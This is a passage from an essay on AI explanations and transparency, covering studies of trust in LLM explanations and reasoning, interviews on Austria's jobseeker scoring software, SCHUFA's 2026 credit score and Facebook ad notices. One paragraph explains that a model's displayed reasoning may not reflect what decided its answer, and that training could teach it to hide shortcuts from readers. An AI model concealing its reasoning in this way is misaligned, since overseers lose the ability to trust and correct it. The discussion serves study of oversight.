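In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from three language models to exam and trivia questions, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models had answered 50% to 63% of the questions correctly. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

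The researchers also compared people's confidence with the models' own, which they calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. They then had the models write explanations that sounded unsure when this probability was low and confident when it was high. With these explanations, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on questions like these. But long, confident prose could still mislead people when a newer model is wrong.

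Explanations can also give a false impression of what a system can do. For *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested systems that answer questions about pictures. They secretly gave the systems some pictures in greyscale, while the 160 participants saw everything in colour. When asked for the season in one photograph, a system answered "fall" and explained that "the trees are green and the grass is dry". It had received the photograph in greyscale, so it had presumably guessed that the trees were green.

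All the greyscale answers in the experiment were wrong. Half the participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the explanations. Sieker and colleagues had hoped that explanations would help people notice that the systems could not see colour. Instead, people who read them rated the systems' ability to recognise colours higher, at an average of about 2.2 out of 5 compared with 1.7. They also rated every other ability higher. The ratings were still low, so the explanations did not persuade people that the systems worked well, but they did make a serious defect seem slightly less serious.

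A larger experiment compared explanations with links to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot. Explanations made people rely more on the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. With either, people felt more confident and were less inclined to ask follow-up questions.

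People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. However, only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and these had arisen naturally, so something else about those three questions may have made people suspicious. The finding about sources is more reliable, because Kim and colleagues controlled which answers included sources. It also suggests that explanations can help people check the facts behind a decision, which most refusal letters don't do. A bank could attach the record of a missed payment, for example, so that the applicant can check it.

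### Reading a model's reasoning

Many newer language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some companies show users this reasoning, and others show a summary. Users may well read it. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine participants said they reviewed such reasoning sometimes or often, though the researchers had recruited people who knew these models well.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether a model's reasoning helps people catch its mistakes. Five groups of 25 people judged the model's answers to science and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem.

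| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures support this only in part. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, which is an improvement. The researchers define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it was

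54.0 / (75.0 + 54.0) ≈ 42%

for people who saw the reasoning, and

54.2 / (60.4 + 54.2) ≈ 47%

for people who saw nothing. By this measure, people did worst without any explanation.

Arguments for and against reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, by about 7 percentage points. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points, or more if we account for each person judging several answers. The idea deserves a larger test. A bank could try something similar by showing loan officers the best reason to doubt each recommendation.

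Participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, and these ratings are more troubling. They rated the one-sided arguments highest, although a different model had written them afterwards, and the first model's actual reasoning lowest. A company that chose between them by user satisfaction would choose an argument written by a model that had no part in producing the answer.

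How the reasoning is laid out also matters. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people the same problems, with the reasoning presented in six formats, and planted a single error in some versions. The three formats people liked best overall had quite different results.

| Format | Liked best by | Found the planted error | Saw an error where there was none |
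|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

Participants were much worse at finding errors with the most popular format than with plain steps. That format won by only two votes, however, and participants rated plain steps the easiest to understand. Choosing by the ratings for ease would therefore have led to the best format here, unlike choosing by overall favourite. Each person checked only one problem for errors in each format, so each percentage for errors is based on fewer than 50 judgements.

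*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people who trusted a model's displayed reasoning more, and agreed with it more, detected fewer of its flaws. This doesn't show that trust made them careless, since noticing a flaw is a good reason to trust the model less.

In all these experiments, readers could at best find mistakes in the text they were shown. They could not tell whether the model had left something out. Lim and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model's written reasoning can differ from what determined its answer. Training could widen this gap. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model might learn to take as many shortcuts as before without mentioning them, and someone who read only the reasoning would think the model had improved.

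### Checking whether an explanation is true

A transparency standard that tests only comprehension or satisfaction can therefore approve a false explanation. Suppose the bank's letter gives low income as the reason for a refusal, but income plays no part in the score. If 95 of 100 readers can say what reason the letter gives, it passes a test of understanding. Most of them may also find it satisfying. The letter fails Mei and colleagues' condition that information must be honest, but its readers have no way to check this.

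To check the letter, somebody has to rerun the software with a higher income and everything else unchanged. The score stays at 510, so the letter is false. The check requires the applicant's data and the version of the software that made the decision, but not necessarily the formula. An inspector could also check the lender who blames renting by changing only whether the applicant rents.

Large models need more tests, because an input may matter only in combination with others. If income counted only for applicants under 25, a test on a 40-year-old would not show that it matters. For a chatbot that carries out tasks, the inspector would also need a record of its actions to compare with its written reasoning. Even then, tests can rarely prove that an explanation is complete, though they can prove it false.

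A bank could give applicants a web page where they change a fact in their application and see the new score. This would resemble the interactive displays that people learned most from in the university admissions experiment. But applicants would have to trust that the page ran the same software the bank used to refuse them, and only somebody with access to both could confirm it.

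## Interviews and surveys on what people want to know

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the questions people answered. Interviews can show what people would ask themselves, and how they talk about a system once somebody has explained it. In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 people about software that Austria's public employment agency, the AMS, planned to use on jobseekers.

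The software used facts such as age, gender, citizenship and education to estimate a jobseeker's chances of finding work, then placed the person in a high, medium or low group. The agency would give its usual support to the medium group and less to the high group, and would refer the low group to another facility. A counsellor could overrule the software. After legal objections, the agency put the system on hold without bringing it into regular use.

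All participants saw the same flow chart, which followed an imaginary jobseeker called Hannah from her first appointment to her final group. Ten read written comments on the chart, ten had a researcher talk them through it, and ten clicked buttons to open the comments. Participants then judged other jobseekers' cases and explained in their own words how the software would treat them. Five were looking for work, and five worked for the employment agency or similar organisations.

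People who read the written version had the most trouble. Some forgot what they had read, and a car mechanic said he found it easier when someone explained things, because he could keep asking until he understood. Of the 20 people in the other two groups, only one would have preferred text. The people who had a conversation talked more and more often related the software to their own lives and beliefs. They rarely asked more than four or five short factual questions, but some raised broader ones, such as whether women automatically got fewer points.

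These results are a weak basis for choosing a format. The researchers judged people's understanding by signs in what they said, such as taking another person's perspective, and people who talk more have more chances to show such signs. The conversation group was also older, with an average age of about 50 compared with 33 among the readers, and it included three of the five employment professionals. Nobody could look back at the explanation during the tasks, which probably made the tasks harder for readers than they would be with a real letter.

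The interviews are more useful for showing how understanding affects people's judgements of fairness. Every participant could comment on whether the software was fair, but those who had struggled with the explanation said much less. One thought a classification was fair because he "was of the same opinion". A jobseeker like him could accept a bad decision just because it sounded plausible.

### What people ask when they can ask anything

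Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let participants choose the questions in a second set of interviews, reported in *Information That Matters*. Twelve people considered the jobseeker software, and another twelve considered a wristband that monitors older people and raises an alarm if they fall. The participants included jobseekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers, all with little or no experience of AI. Each had to vote on whether to adopt the system, as if in a small referendum.

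Before voting, participants could question a researcher for half an hour. For the first 15 minutes, they asked whatever occurred to them. For the last 15 minutes, they also had a list of questions that earlier researchers had collected from people who design and develop AI.

| Subject | Questions asked | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Why and how an organisation introduces the system | 69 | What does society gain from it? |
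| How people would use it | 89 | How can somebody correct a mistake? |
| The data | 43 | Where do the data come from? |
| How the system itself works | 187 | Which facts does it consider? |

The numbers are approximate, since the counts for the separate topics in the first row add up to 78. They also depend heavily on the list, because participants asked most questions about data, and many about how the system works, only after seeing it. The list contained none of the 13 types of question grouped in the first two rows, so participants thought of those themselves.

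Standard explanation methods answer few of these questions. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) describes common methods that explain a single result through feature importance, a counterfactual explanation, or the training examples that mattered most. None of these would tell a jobseeker why the agency wanted the software, who had paid for it, or whether a counsellor would still listen to them. Participants asked 18 questions about the intention behind a system, mostly about the jobseeker software. Vredenburgh argues that people are owed the reasons for a rule, and not only an account of how software applied it, and participants asked about such reasons unprompted.

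However, Schmude's participants were voting on a system, not contesting a decision. They asked only six questions about how a system would handle a particular case. Someone who was refused a loan would probably start with their own case and ask what to change, and a counterfactual explanation can answer that question.

The type of system also affected the questions. Of the 31 questions about which facts a system took into account and why, 28 were about the jobseeker software. Of the 31 about everyday operation, such as whether one can shower with the device, 30 were about the wristband. Bank customers might ask different questions, so a bank would have to interview its own customers.

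Half an hour with a willing expert did not solve every problem. Several participants felt they were missing something but could not say what. A list of possible questions could help them, and several did find the developers' list useful. Others wanted somebody else's judgement. One asked the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?" Relying on an adviser is a reasonable way to deal with a complicated subject, and debt advisers and consumer groups exist for this purpose, but the adviser has to be trustworthy.

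A few people did not expect to care about the system even if an organisation used it on them. Some felt this way because they thought their views would make no difference, and clearer writing would not change that.

After the explanations, nine of the 24 participants felt more confident about their vote, but only four said they understood the system better, and six said they understood it less well. Some of those six may have learned the most. A jobseeker said the conversation had made them realise how little they understood, while a retired participant who claimed to understand AI well cited television programmes watched during sleepless nights.

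A good answer can also reveal a problem that the person asking wasn't looking for. An employment counsellor asked what "regional labour market" meant in the software and learned that it was partly a proxy for where a jobseeker lived. The counsellor called this "quite discriminatory". A list of Hannah's points would have revealed the problem only if it also explained the label.

### Explanations that stay with the engineers

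Organisations may not show the explanations they have to the people affected. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Roughly 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the other 30 could describe how their organisations used them. The most common audience for explanations was the engineers who had built the model and wanted to find its faults, followed by specialists such as loan officers and content moderators.

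The researchers describe eight examples in detail. In five, the explanations went to engineers, and in the other three they went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None went to an affected person. One organisation gave engineers counterfactual explanations for a model concerning access to Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme, though a patient might well want to know what would have changed the result.

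The interviewees had practical reasons for keeping explanations inside the organisation:

- Explanations often conflicted with what specialists knew, because models pick up coincidences in their data. That makes an explanation useful to an engineer looking for faults but embarrassing in a letter.
- Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited.
- Counterfactuals could describe changes that nobody can make in real life.
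- Some explanations could reveal private information from the training data.

The first reason is uncomfortable for a bank, because if a faithful explanation makes no sense to a loan officer, the fault may lie in the model. Withholding the explanation then protects the model from criticism. The last reason is stronger, since one borrower has no right to learn another's history. But it mainly concerns explanations that use other people's records, and a refusal letter doesn't need that kind of explanation.

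Most of the organisations that used explanation tools belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies. These organisations were probably more interested in responsible AI than the average lender. But a bank that already sent customers plain reasons under American credit law might not have thought of this as using an explanation tool. The interviews show where these new tools were first used, but they do not measure how many people receive reasons.

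Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020) repeated the conclusion in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, after a workshop with 33 people. This adds little independent support, because the statement rests partly on the earlier interviews. The participants were 15 developers, three designers, six lawyers and nine policymakers, so the workshop on serving outsiders had no group recruited as end users or affected people. Still, the discussion raised a problem with simply calling for more explanations. When landlords use software to screen tenants, explaining refusals to everyone could widen the gap between applicants. Agents and experienced applicants might use the reasons to improve their next application, while applicants with less knowledge or help might go on being refused.

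Chatbots that explain their own answers have spread since 2020. A survey by Smith and colleagues provides more recent evidence about whom transparency serves. But they asked people about features of generative AI and did not ask organisations who sees their explanation tools, so the survey can't show whether the practice Bhatt described has ended.

### Similar aims, different access

Smith and colleagues collected answers between October 2025 and April 2026 from 250 end users, 94 builders and 56 policymakers. They recruited 290 participants on Prolific, a website for paid research, and most of the others through their own professional networks. About two-thirds were under 35, and about two-thirds lived in the United States or South Africa. The results therefore describe fairly young people who know how to use online tools, and older or less connected users might report more difficulty.

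The survey covered 13 features. Six are things users may see while using a tool, such as sources, plain-language explanations, confidence indicators and limits on suitable use. The other seven, such as independent audits, privacy policies and ways to challenge a mistake, concern how a company runs the system. Participants rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 5. They also answered "yes", "no" or that they did not know when asked whether the generative AI tool they had used most recently, or one they used regularly, had each feature.

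The researchers converted the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available. They left out everyone who did not know. In an invented example, people give audits an average rating of 4.2, which becomes

(4.2 − 1) / 4 × 100 = 80

Of 100 people, 30 say that their tool has been audited, 45 say that it has not, and 25 don't know. The availability is

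30 / (30 + 45) = 40%

and the gap is 80 − 40 = 40 points. If the researchers had counted the 25 as people for whom the feature was unavailable, the gap would have been 50. This choice matters in the real survey, because 121 of the 400 participants did not know whether independent audits were available. For the features that users see directly, only between 10 and 35 people were unsure.

| | End users | Builders | Policymakers |
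|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance, out of 100 | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Average perceived availability | 46.9% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| Average gap, according to the paper's text | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Average gap, according to its main figure | 35.6 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| Current practice meets their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Knew of or had used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Knew of or had used model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |

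The two sets of averages differ slightly, and subtracting the second row from the first gives another figure for builders, 18.6. The researchers may have averaged across people in one place and across features in another. End users have by far the largest gap in every calculation.

The gap is also an odd quantity because it subtracts a percentage of people from a rating, so a gap of 35 doesn't mean that 35% of users lack something they need. It is safer to use the gap to compare groups. All three groups rated the features about equally important, so nearly all of the difference between their gaps comes from what they thought was available.

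People may misjudge what information is available to them. Among those who answered yes or no, 80% of builders but only 66% of end users said that their tool provided clear information about privacy. The two groups may have used different tools, but some of the users probably had the same information and did not know where to find it. Smith and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of builders' power over what gets made, but it is equally consistent with builders knowing better where to look. The two explanations call for different remedies, since a company can address the second by putting existing information where people will see it.

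Users were far less likely than builders to have heard of system cards. Among people who had, users rated the cards' usefulness at 69 out of 100 and builders at 80, a much smaller difference than the one in awareness. But users who have heard of system cards are likely to be unusually interested in AI, so these ratings don't show that most users would find the cards nearly as useful as builders do. Someone may also call a 200-page report useful after understanding only a small part of it.

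Users and developers in the survey wanted broadly similar things. Asked which two things mattered most when using AI tools, all three groups most often chose being able to trust that the output is accurate and protecting their privacy. All three also ranked protecting sensitive information among their top two goals for transparency. The groups differed mostly in degree. Users cared more than builders about accuracy and sources, while builders cared more about understanding how the system works.

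Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since a builder asked what matters when using a chatbot answers as a user. Changing the task changed what builders wanted to know. When the survey asked them to imagine choosing a model for a product, 77% put at least one feature about how a company runs its system among their three most useful, compared with 56% when the task was asking a chatbot a simple factual question.

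Users' priorities also changed with the task. Only 12% chose a statement of the tool's limits for a question about where the magnetic north pole is, but 44% did for one about what could cause a headache lasting more than four hours. The wording of the statements probably contributed. The first said that the tool was only for "educational study support", which hardly helps someone looking up a fact, while the second advised people to consult a medical professional. Even so, the result supports the view of Suresh and colleagues that designers should consider what people are trying to do, not only their job titles.

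Ratings alone would have hidden such priorities, because every feature's average importance was at least 3.97 out of 5 in every group. A company that relied on ratings would conclude that people want everything. Forcing people to choose is more informative. Users rated labels that identify AI as highly as builders did, but when people had to pick what mattered most, only 13% to 15% of users and builders chose knowing that something was AI-generated, compared with a third of policymakers. This is the main information that Article 50 of the AI Act guarantees to the public.

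The popularity of a feature is also no evidence that it will help. For the factual question, 74% of all participants chose a plain-language explanation as one of the three most useful features, 64% chose sources and 48% chose a statement of confidence. But in the chatbot experiments described earlier, both sources and explanations worded to match the model's confidence helped people judge answers better than ordinary explanations did, so the most popular feature has the weakest experimental support. Confidence indicators, for which users had a gap of 55 points, seem a better feature to add, as long as the stated confidence is accurate. Bhatt and colleagues warn that the probabilities a model produces can be a poor guide to how often it is right.

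Smith and colleagues also held a focus group with 20 of the end users. One participant wanted to know where their data went and then asked, "Who is going to hold them responsible?" A clearer privacy policy could answer the first question but not the second, which concerns what happens to a company that breaks its promises.

### Accuracy or an explanation

People may value explanations and still be willing to give them up for something else. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies, with 2,475 participants in total, that asked how much it mattered that people could understand an AI system's decisions. Representative samples in the United States and the United Kingdom rated this 3.70 and 3.68 out of 5 on average. Ratings were higher when more was at stake and when the system allocated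 something scarce, such as vaccines.

The researchers then asked people to choose between accuracy and explainability on a slider, which ran from a system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" to one that was completely explainable but "not at all accurate". In the largest study, 1,344 Americans used it for decisions about vaccines, hurricane rescue, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on flights. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high, even though high stakes also made people value explanations more.

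The average preference was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral point, so many people must have leaned the other way. The ends of the slider were also unrealistic, since nobody has a use for a system that is not at all accurate. The instructions described accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge may have made it more attractive. The instructions did not mention that an explanation can help somebody find a mistake.

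Two British citizens' juries had more time to think about the choice, spending five days in February 2019 hearing from experts and debating. The organisers selected 18 people for each jury, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, to resemble the population of England. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports how the 36 jurors voted on three imaginary systems. One was less accurate than a human expert but fully explained its decisions, one matched the expert and gave a partial explanation, and one beat the expert but gave no explanation.

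| Decision | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys with patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Charging a minor offender or offering rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

For the medical decisions, jurors thought mainly of saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One compared getting a kidney to winning a lottery, saying "you just need to know that you won". That is persuasive for a patient who gets a kidney, but a patient whom the software keeps passing over might want to know why.

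For decisions about jobs and criminal justice, jurors wanted people to be able to learn from a decision and do better next time. They also worried that past decisions had left bias in the data, and thought explanations would help people find it. Separate juries run by the RSA, a British charity, also worried about unexplained hiring decisions. None of these juries considered loans, but a refused borrower resembles a rejected job applicant more than a stroke patient, because the borrower has time to read the reasons and may be able to act on them.

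The contrast between medicine and the other fields is less certain than the votes suggest. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supports stroke survivors. The witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems, such as recruitment agency staff, rather than people who would be assessed by them. Jurors might have voted differently after hearing other witnesses. The two juries also disagreed about recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the partial explanation, while the Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems.

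van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a general right to an explanation of every AI decision may not match what the public wants, and that the rules should differ between fields. That is sensible where an explanation really does cost accuracy. But they add that simple models are sometimes about as accurate as complex ones, in which case there is nothing to trade. A lender that cites public support for accuracy should first have to show that a model it can explain would perform worse.

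Explanations can also make the final decisions more accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's simple formula wrongly refuses 50 of 1,000 applicants and an opaque model wrongly refuses 40. The bank gives clear reasons for the formula's decisions, and 15 of the 50 people get a mistake in their file corrected. The formula then leaves 35 wrongful refusals, while the opaque model still leaves 40 if the people it refuses can't tell what to challenge. Most wrongful refusals may have nothing to do with errors in a file, but neither the slider nor the jury vote let people take corrections into account.

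The general public's opinions may also differ from those of the people an AI system makes decisions about. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) asked welfare claimants and other people about AI that would process claims faster but less accurately, for example by saving a week but losing 5% in accuracy. Claimants were more averse to AI than non-claimants, whatever the balance between speed and accuracy. The study was about speed rather than explanations, but a bank would have the same problem if it asked its customers whether they need reasons for a refusal, because most respondents will never have been refused.

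## Explanations in use: credit scores, advertisements and hiring

Outside the laboratory, organisations write explanations for their own reasons, and the people who receive them have something at stake. But organisations don't assign these explanations at random, and the readers who complain don't represent all readers.

### A credit score that people can add up

SCHUFA, the German credit agency in several of the court cases described earlier, has gone further than most companies in publishing how it scores people. On 17 March 2026 it introduced a new score, which Huertas describes in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. The score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of the points SCHUFA awards for each of twelve published criteria. Borrowers and companies see the same number, and SCHUFA calls the score "the world's first completely transparent score"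 for credit checks.

The simplest criterion is whether a bank or other company has reported checking a person's identity. SCHUFA gives 38 points for a reported check and none otherwise.

Another criterion counts how often a person has applied for or opened a current account or credit card in the past twelve months. SCHUFA gives 117 points for none, 82 for one, 44 for two, and 0 for three or more. Applications and openings within 28 days count as one. Anyone who reads the page can therefore work out, before applying, how timing will affect their points. Someone with no recent applications who applies for three credit cards within a fortnight drops from 117 points to 82. If they apply for one card every two months instead, they drop to 0.

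The table shows the range for these two criteria and five others.

| Criterion | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100 (default just settled) | 264 (none) |
| Accounts and credit cards applied for or opened in the past year | 0 (three or more) | 117 (none) |
| Credit checks by companies other than banks in the past year | 0 (four or more) | 99 (none or one) |
| Time at current address | 0 (up to seven months) | 94 (20 years or more) |
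| Age of oldest credit card | 0 (under six months) | 81 (15 years or more) |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 (under three months) | 69 (20 years or more) |
| Identity check | 0 (none reported) | 38 (reported) |

Payment defaults affect the score most. SCHUFA gives 264 points to people who have never had one and 100 to people who have just settled one, which is presumably why the scale starts at 100. According to Huertas, the 100 points rise to 135 after one year and 152 after two, so a person who settled a default two years ago still has 112 fewer points than someone who never defaulted. SCHUFA doesn't calculate a score for people with an unsettled default.

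Because the points add up, a person who knows the value of one criterion can predict how it will affect their score, regardless of the rest of their record. The invented bank's twelve-year rule would make this prediction unreliable, because a missed payment lowers long-standing customers' scores by less.

People can see their score in a free online account after identifying themselves with an electronic identity card or a PIN sent by post. Huertas reports that SCHUFA updates the data and scores at the start of each quarter. If somebody applies for a credit card in January and moves house in February, both changes may therefore affect their score at the same time in April. People could still use the points to separate the two effects, but only if they knew their previous points. In September SCHUFA announced that the account would also show how a score has changed, according to mobiFlip's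 *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026).

### The lender may use a different score

A borrower who understands all twelve criteria may still not understand a refusal, because the lender may have used something else. The new score replaces six older ones for different industries, but companies have until the end of 2028 to switch. SCHUFA said that around 25% of the companies that used the older scores had switched, including only eight of its 100 largest score customers. If large customers request more scores than small ones, the new score was probably used in less than a quarter of credit checks. SCHUFA expected about half of all customers, and 25 of the largest 100, to be using it by the end of 2026.

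The old and new scores can rate the same person differently. SCHUFA says that companies' credit inquiries made up 40% of the old score for banks but make up only about 20% of the new one. Someone who applied for several loans last year could therefore see a respectable new score in their online account, while a bank that still uses the old score sees a much worse one.

There will still be other scores after 2028. On 30 September, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA had been selling a separate mortgage score since the summer of 2025. According to mobiFlip's summary, this score gets about 300 requests a week. That is few for a company with data on 68 million people, but a mortgage is the largest loan most people ever take out. Some large customers can also buy extra information from a pool of 40 criteria. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive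 in Gefahr* (2026) gives the number of a person's existing loans as an example, and adds that the mortgage score uses different criteria and weights from the public one.

SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score. IT Finanzmagazin, although very critical of SCHUFA, agrees that a bank shouldn't assess a mortgage of 500,000 euros in the same way as a consumer loan of 5,000. That is a good reason to have two scores, but not a good reason to explain only one of them to borrowers.

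SCHUFA can tell people how it arrived at a score of 695 points, but each lender uses its own rules to decide whether 695 is enough. In *Fehlende Transparenz bei Kreditentscheidungen* (2025), the consumer federation vzbv studied how lenders explain refusals and named the opaque calculation of creditworthiness as a central problem.

German law has recently made it easier to ask about scores. Since 20 November, the new section 37a has required SCHUFA to disclose what influences a score most (Schaaf, 2026, *Schufa*). In October, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in the cases of four people who wanted more than the scores, rating levels and types of data that SCHUFA sent them in 2023. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, reports that people must still prove that a score decided the outcome, but courts will presume it did if a company received the score and turned the person down soon afterwards.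 Where the right to an explanation applies, letters like those from 2023 are not enough. The court left open how much more SCHUFA must say and sent the cases back to Dresden.

### Three different complaints

In June, vzbv published a report on what people told consumer advice centres between March and May about the new score. Advisers recorded these cases because they were particularly striking, and vzbv warns that they cannot show how common such problems are, either among people who seek advice or in the population. People who understood their score would have had little reason to seek advice. The cases are still useful because they contain three complaints that call for different remedies.

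Some people couldn't tell why their score had changed. Their finances were the same, but SCHUFA had moved them from "excellent" or "very good" to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient". One person's score had risen under the old system and, by their own account, crashed a day later under the new one.

Publishing the criteria does not answer these people's question, because they were comparing their new score with their old one. The points can explain why somebody has 695 rather than 776, the start of the top class according to Expatica, but not why the same person was rated excellent last week, since the old score used different criteria and weights. SCHUFA had announced that the two scores were not comparable, and several of the people knew this. A more helpful explanation for them would have been something like: "Nothing in your record has got worse. The new score gives more weight to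 how long you have lived at your address, and you moved last year."

Other people who had asked SCHUFA got only a general reply, or none. One received a description of the method but no answer to their specific questions. Another wrote in early April and was still waiting on 3 May. A third disagreed with their score, and SCHUFA told them it was correct and could not be changed.

In one of these cases, transparency was of limited help to a consumer in Lower Saxony who wanted SCHUFA to correct how long they had lived at their address. SCHUFA gives up to 94 points for this, so a wrong date can matter a lot. The consumer had found the relevant fact and knew what they wanted changed, but SCHUFA would correct it only if they paid for an official certificate of residence, and it didn't tell them where its own date had come from. SCHUFA has reason to ask for proof, because people could otherwise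 exaggerate how long they had lived somewhere, but it could accept free proof, or pay for the certificate when the error turns out to be its own.

The remaining complaints came from people who understood a criterion but thought it unfair. One asked, "What has my home got to do with my finances?" A 22-year-old objected to losing points for having a short history, which is normal at that age. Others resented being penalised for switching to a cheaper bank account.

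The published points show how much such a change can cost. Suppose that someone has had one current account with an overdraft for twenty years, has no other bank contract, and hasn't applied for an account or card in the past year. SCHUFA gives 69 points for a bank contract of that age and none for one that is less than three months old. If SCHUFA stops counting the old account once it closes, switching banks costs this person

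69 + (117 − 82) = 104 points

A clearer explanation would not remove this objection, and might well lead more people to share it. SCHUFA justifies the address criterion on the statistical grounds that people who have lived somewhere for only a short time have a higher risk of payment difficulties. This is a real reason, of the kind Vredenburgh thinks institutions owe people for their rules. But a person who moved for a better-paid job may accept the statistic and still think it unfair to be judged by it.

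Some of these people may also have misread the criteria. One objected to the points for an old credit card, asking whether it was better to live on credit for longer. SCHUFA bases those points on the card's age, not the amount borrowed, with up to 81 for a card at least 15 years old, so a person who pays off the card every month gets them too. Another complained of losing points for regularly changing provider. SCHUFA gives the full 99 points to people with no more than one credit check from outside banking in a year, so one new electricity or phone contract a year would not reduce them. However, vzbv also reports the complaint that people can't control how often companies check them and can lose points this way even if they pay every bill.

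SCHUFA's answers to such criticism are mostly about the score as a whole. Its figures, which Huertas reports, are that 83% of people stay in the same class under the new system, 9% move up and 8% move down, usually from "excellent" to "good". If this applies to everyone on file, the last group contains

0.08 × 68 million ≈ 5.4 million people

so a small percentage can still leave a lot of people wanting an explanation. vzbv notes that SCHUFA says it is working on the problem of changing accounts. On age, a consumer advice centre told Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?* that young people's complaint was only partly justified.

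None of this measures how many people understand the new score. SCHUFA or vzbv could find out by asking questions that have right answers, such as how many points a person with no recent applications would lose by applying for three cards, one every two months. Someone who answers 35 has understood the 28-day rule but wrongly applied it to applications two months apart.

### "Why am I seeing this ad?"

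SCHUFA's published points appear to describe its score accurately. Researchers who checked Facebook's explanations of its advertisements found them less reliable. Users could click on an advertisement to read why they were seeing it. The reason given was typically that the advertiser wanted to reach people with a particular interest, along with a sentence about other possible reasons.

In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested whether these notices were true. They collected advertisements and notices from 35 users through a browser extension. They also bought advertisements and aimed them at participants, so they knew exactly which characteristics they had targeted and could compare these with the notices. Ordinary users could not have made this comparison.

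The notices were often incomplete. Apart from age, gender and location, they mentioned at most one of the characteristics the advertiser had selected, usually the most common one. If a lender aimed an advertisement at people interested in both football and debt relief, the notice would mention only football, because far more people are interested in it. The notice would be accurate, but the reader would have no reason to suspect that the lender was looking for people in financial trouble. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive choice by adding a popular interest.

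Some notices were also misleading because they suggested characteristics that the advertiser had never specified. The notices stated only that these characteristics "may" have played a part, but readers had no way to tell whether they did.

Even a full list of the advertiser's choices would leave out Facebook's own. In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought job and housing advertisements aimed at broad audiences and found that Facebook showed them to groups that differed markedly by gender and race, though the advertisers had not asked for this. Facebook's software chose viewers by predicting who would respond to each advertisement. A woman who is shown fewer advertisements for timber industry jobs can't click on the ones Facebook didn't show her.

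European law has changed since then. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has applied to Facebook since August 2023. Article 26 requires platforms to give users meaningful information about the "main parameters" that determined who would see an advertisement, and about how to change them. This covers the platform's choice of audience as well as the advertiser's. The Act also bans showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health or religion, and showing children any advertisements based on profiling. Meta, which owns Facebook, announced in February 2023 that it would give more detail in its notices about how users' activity informs the models that choose advertisements.

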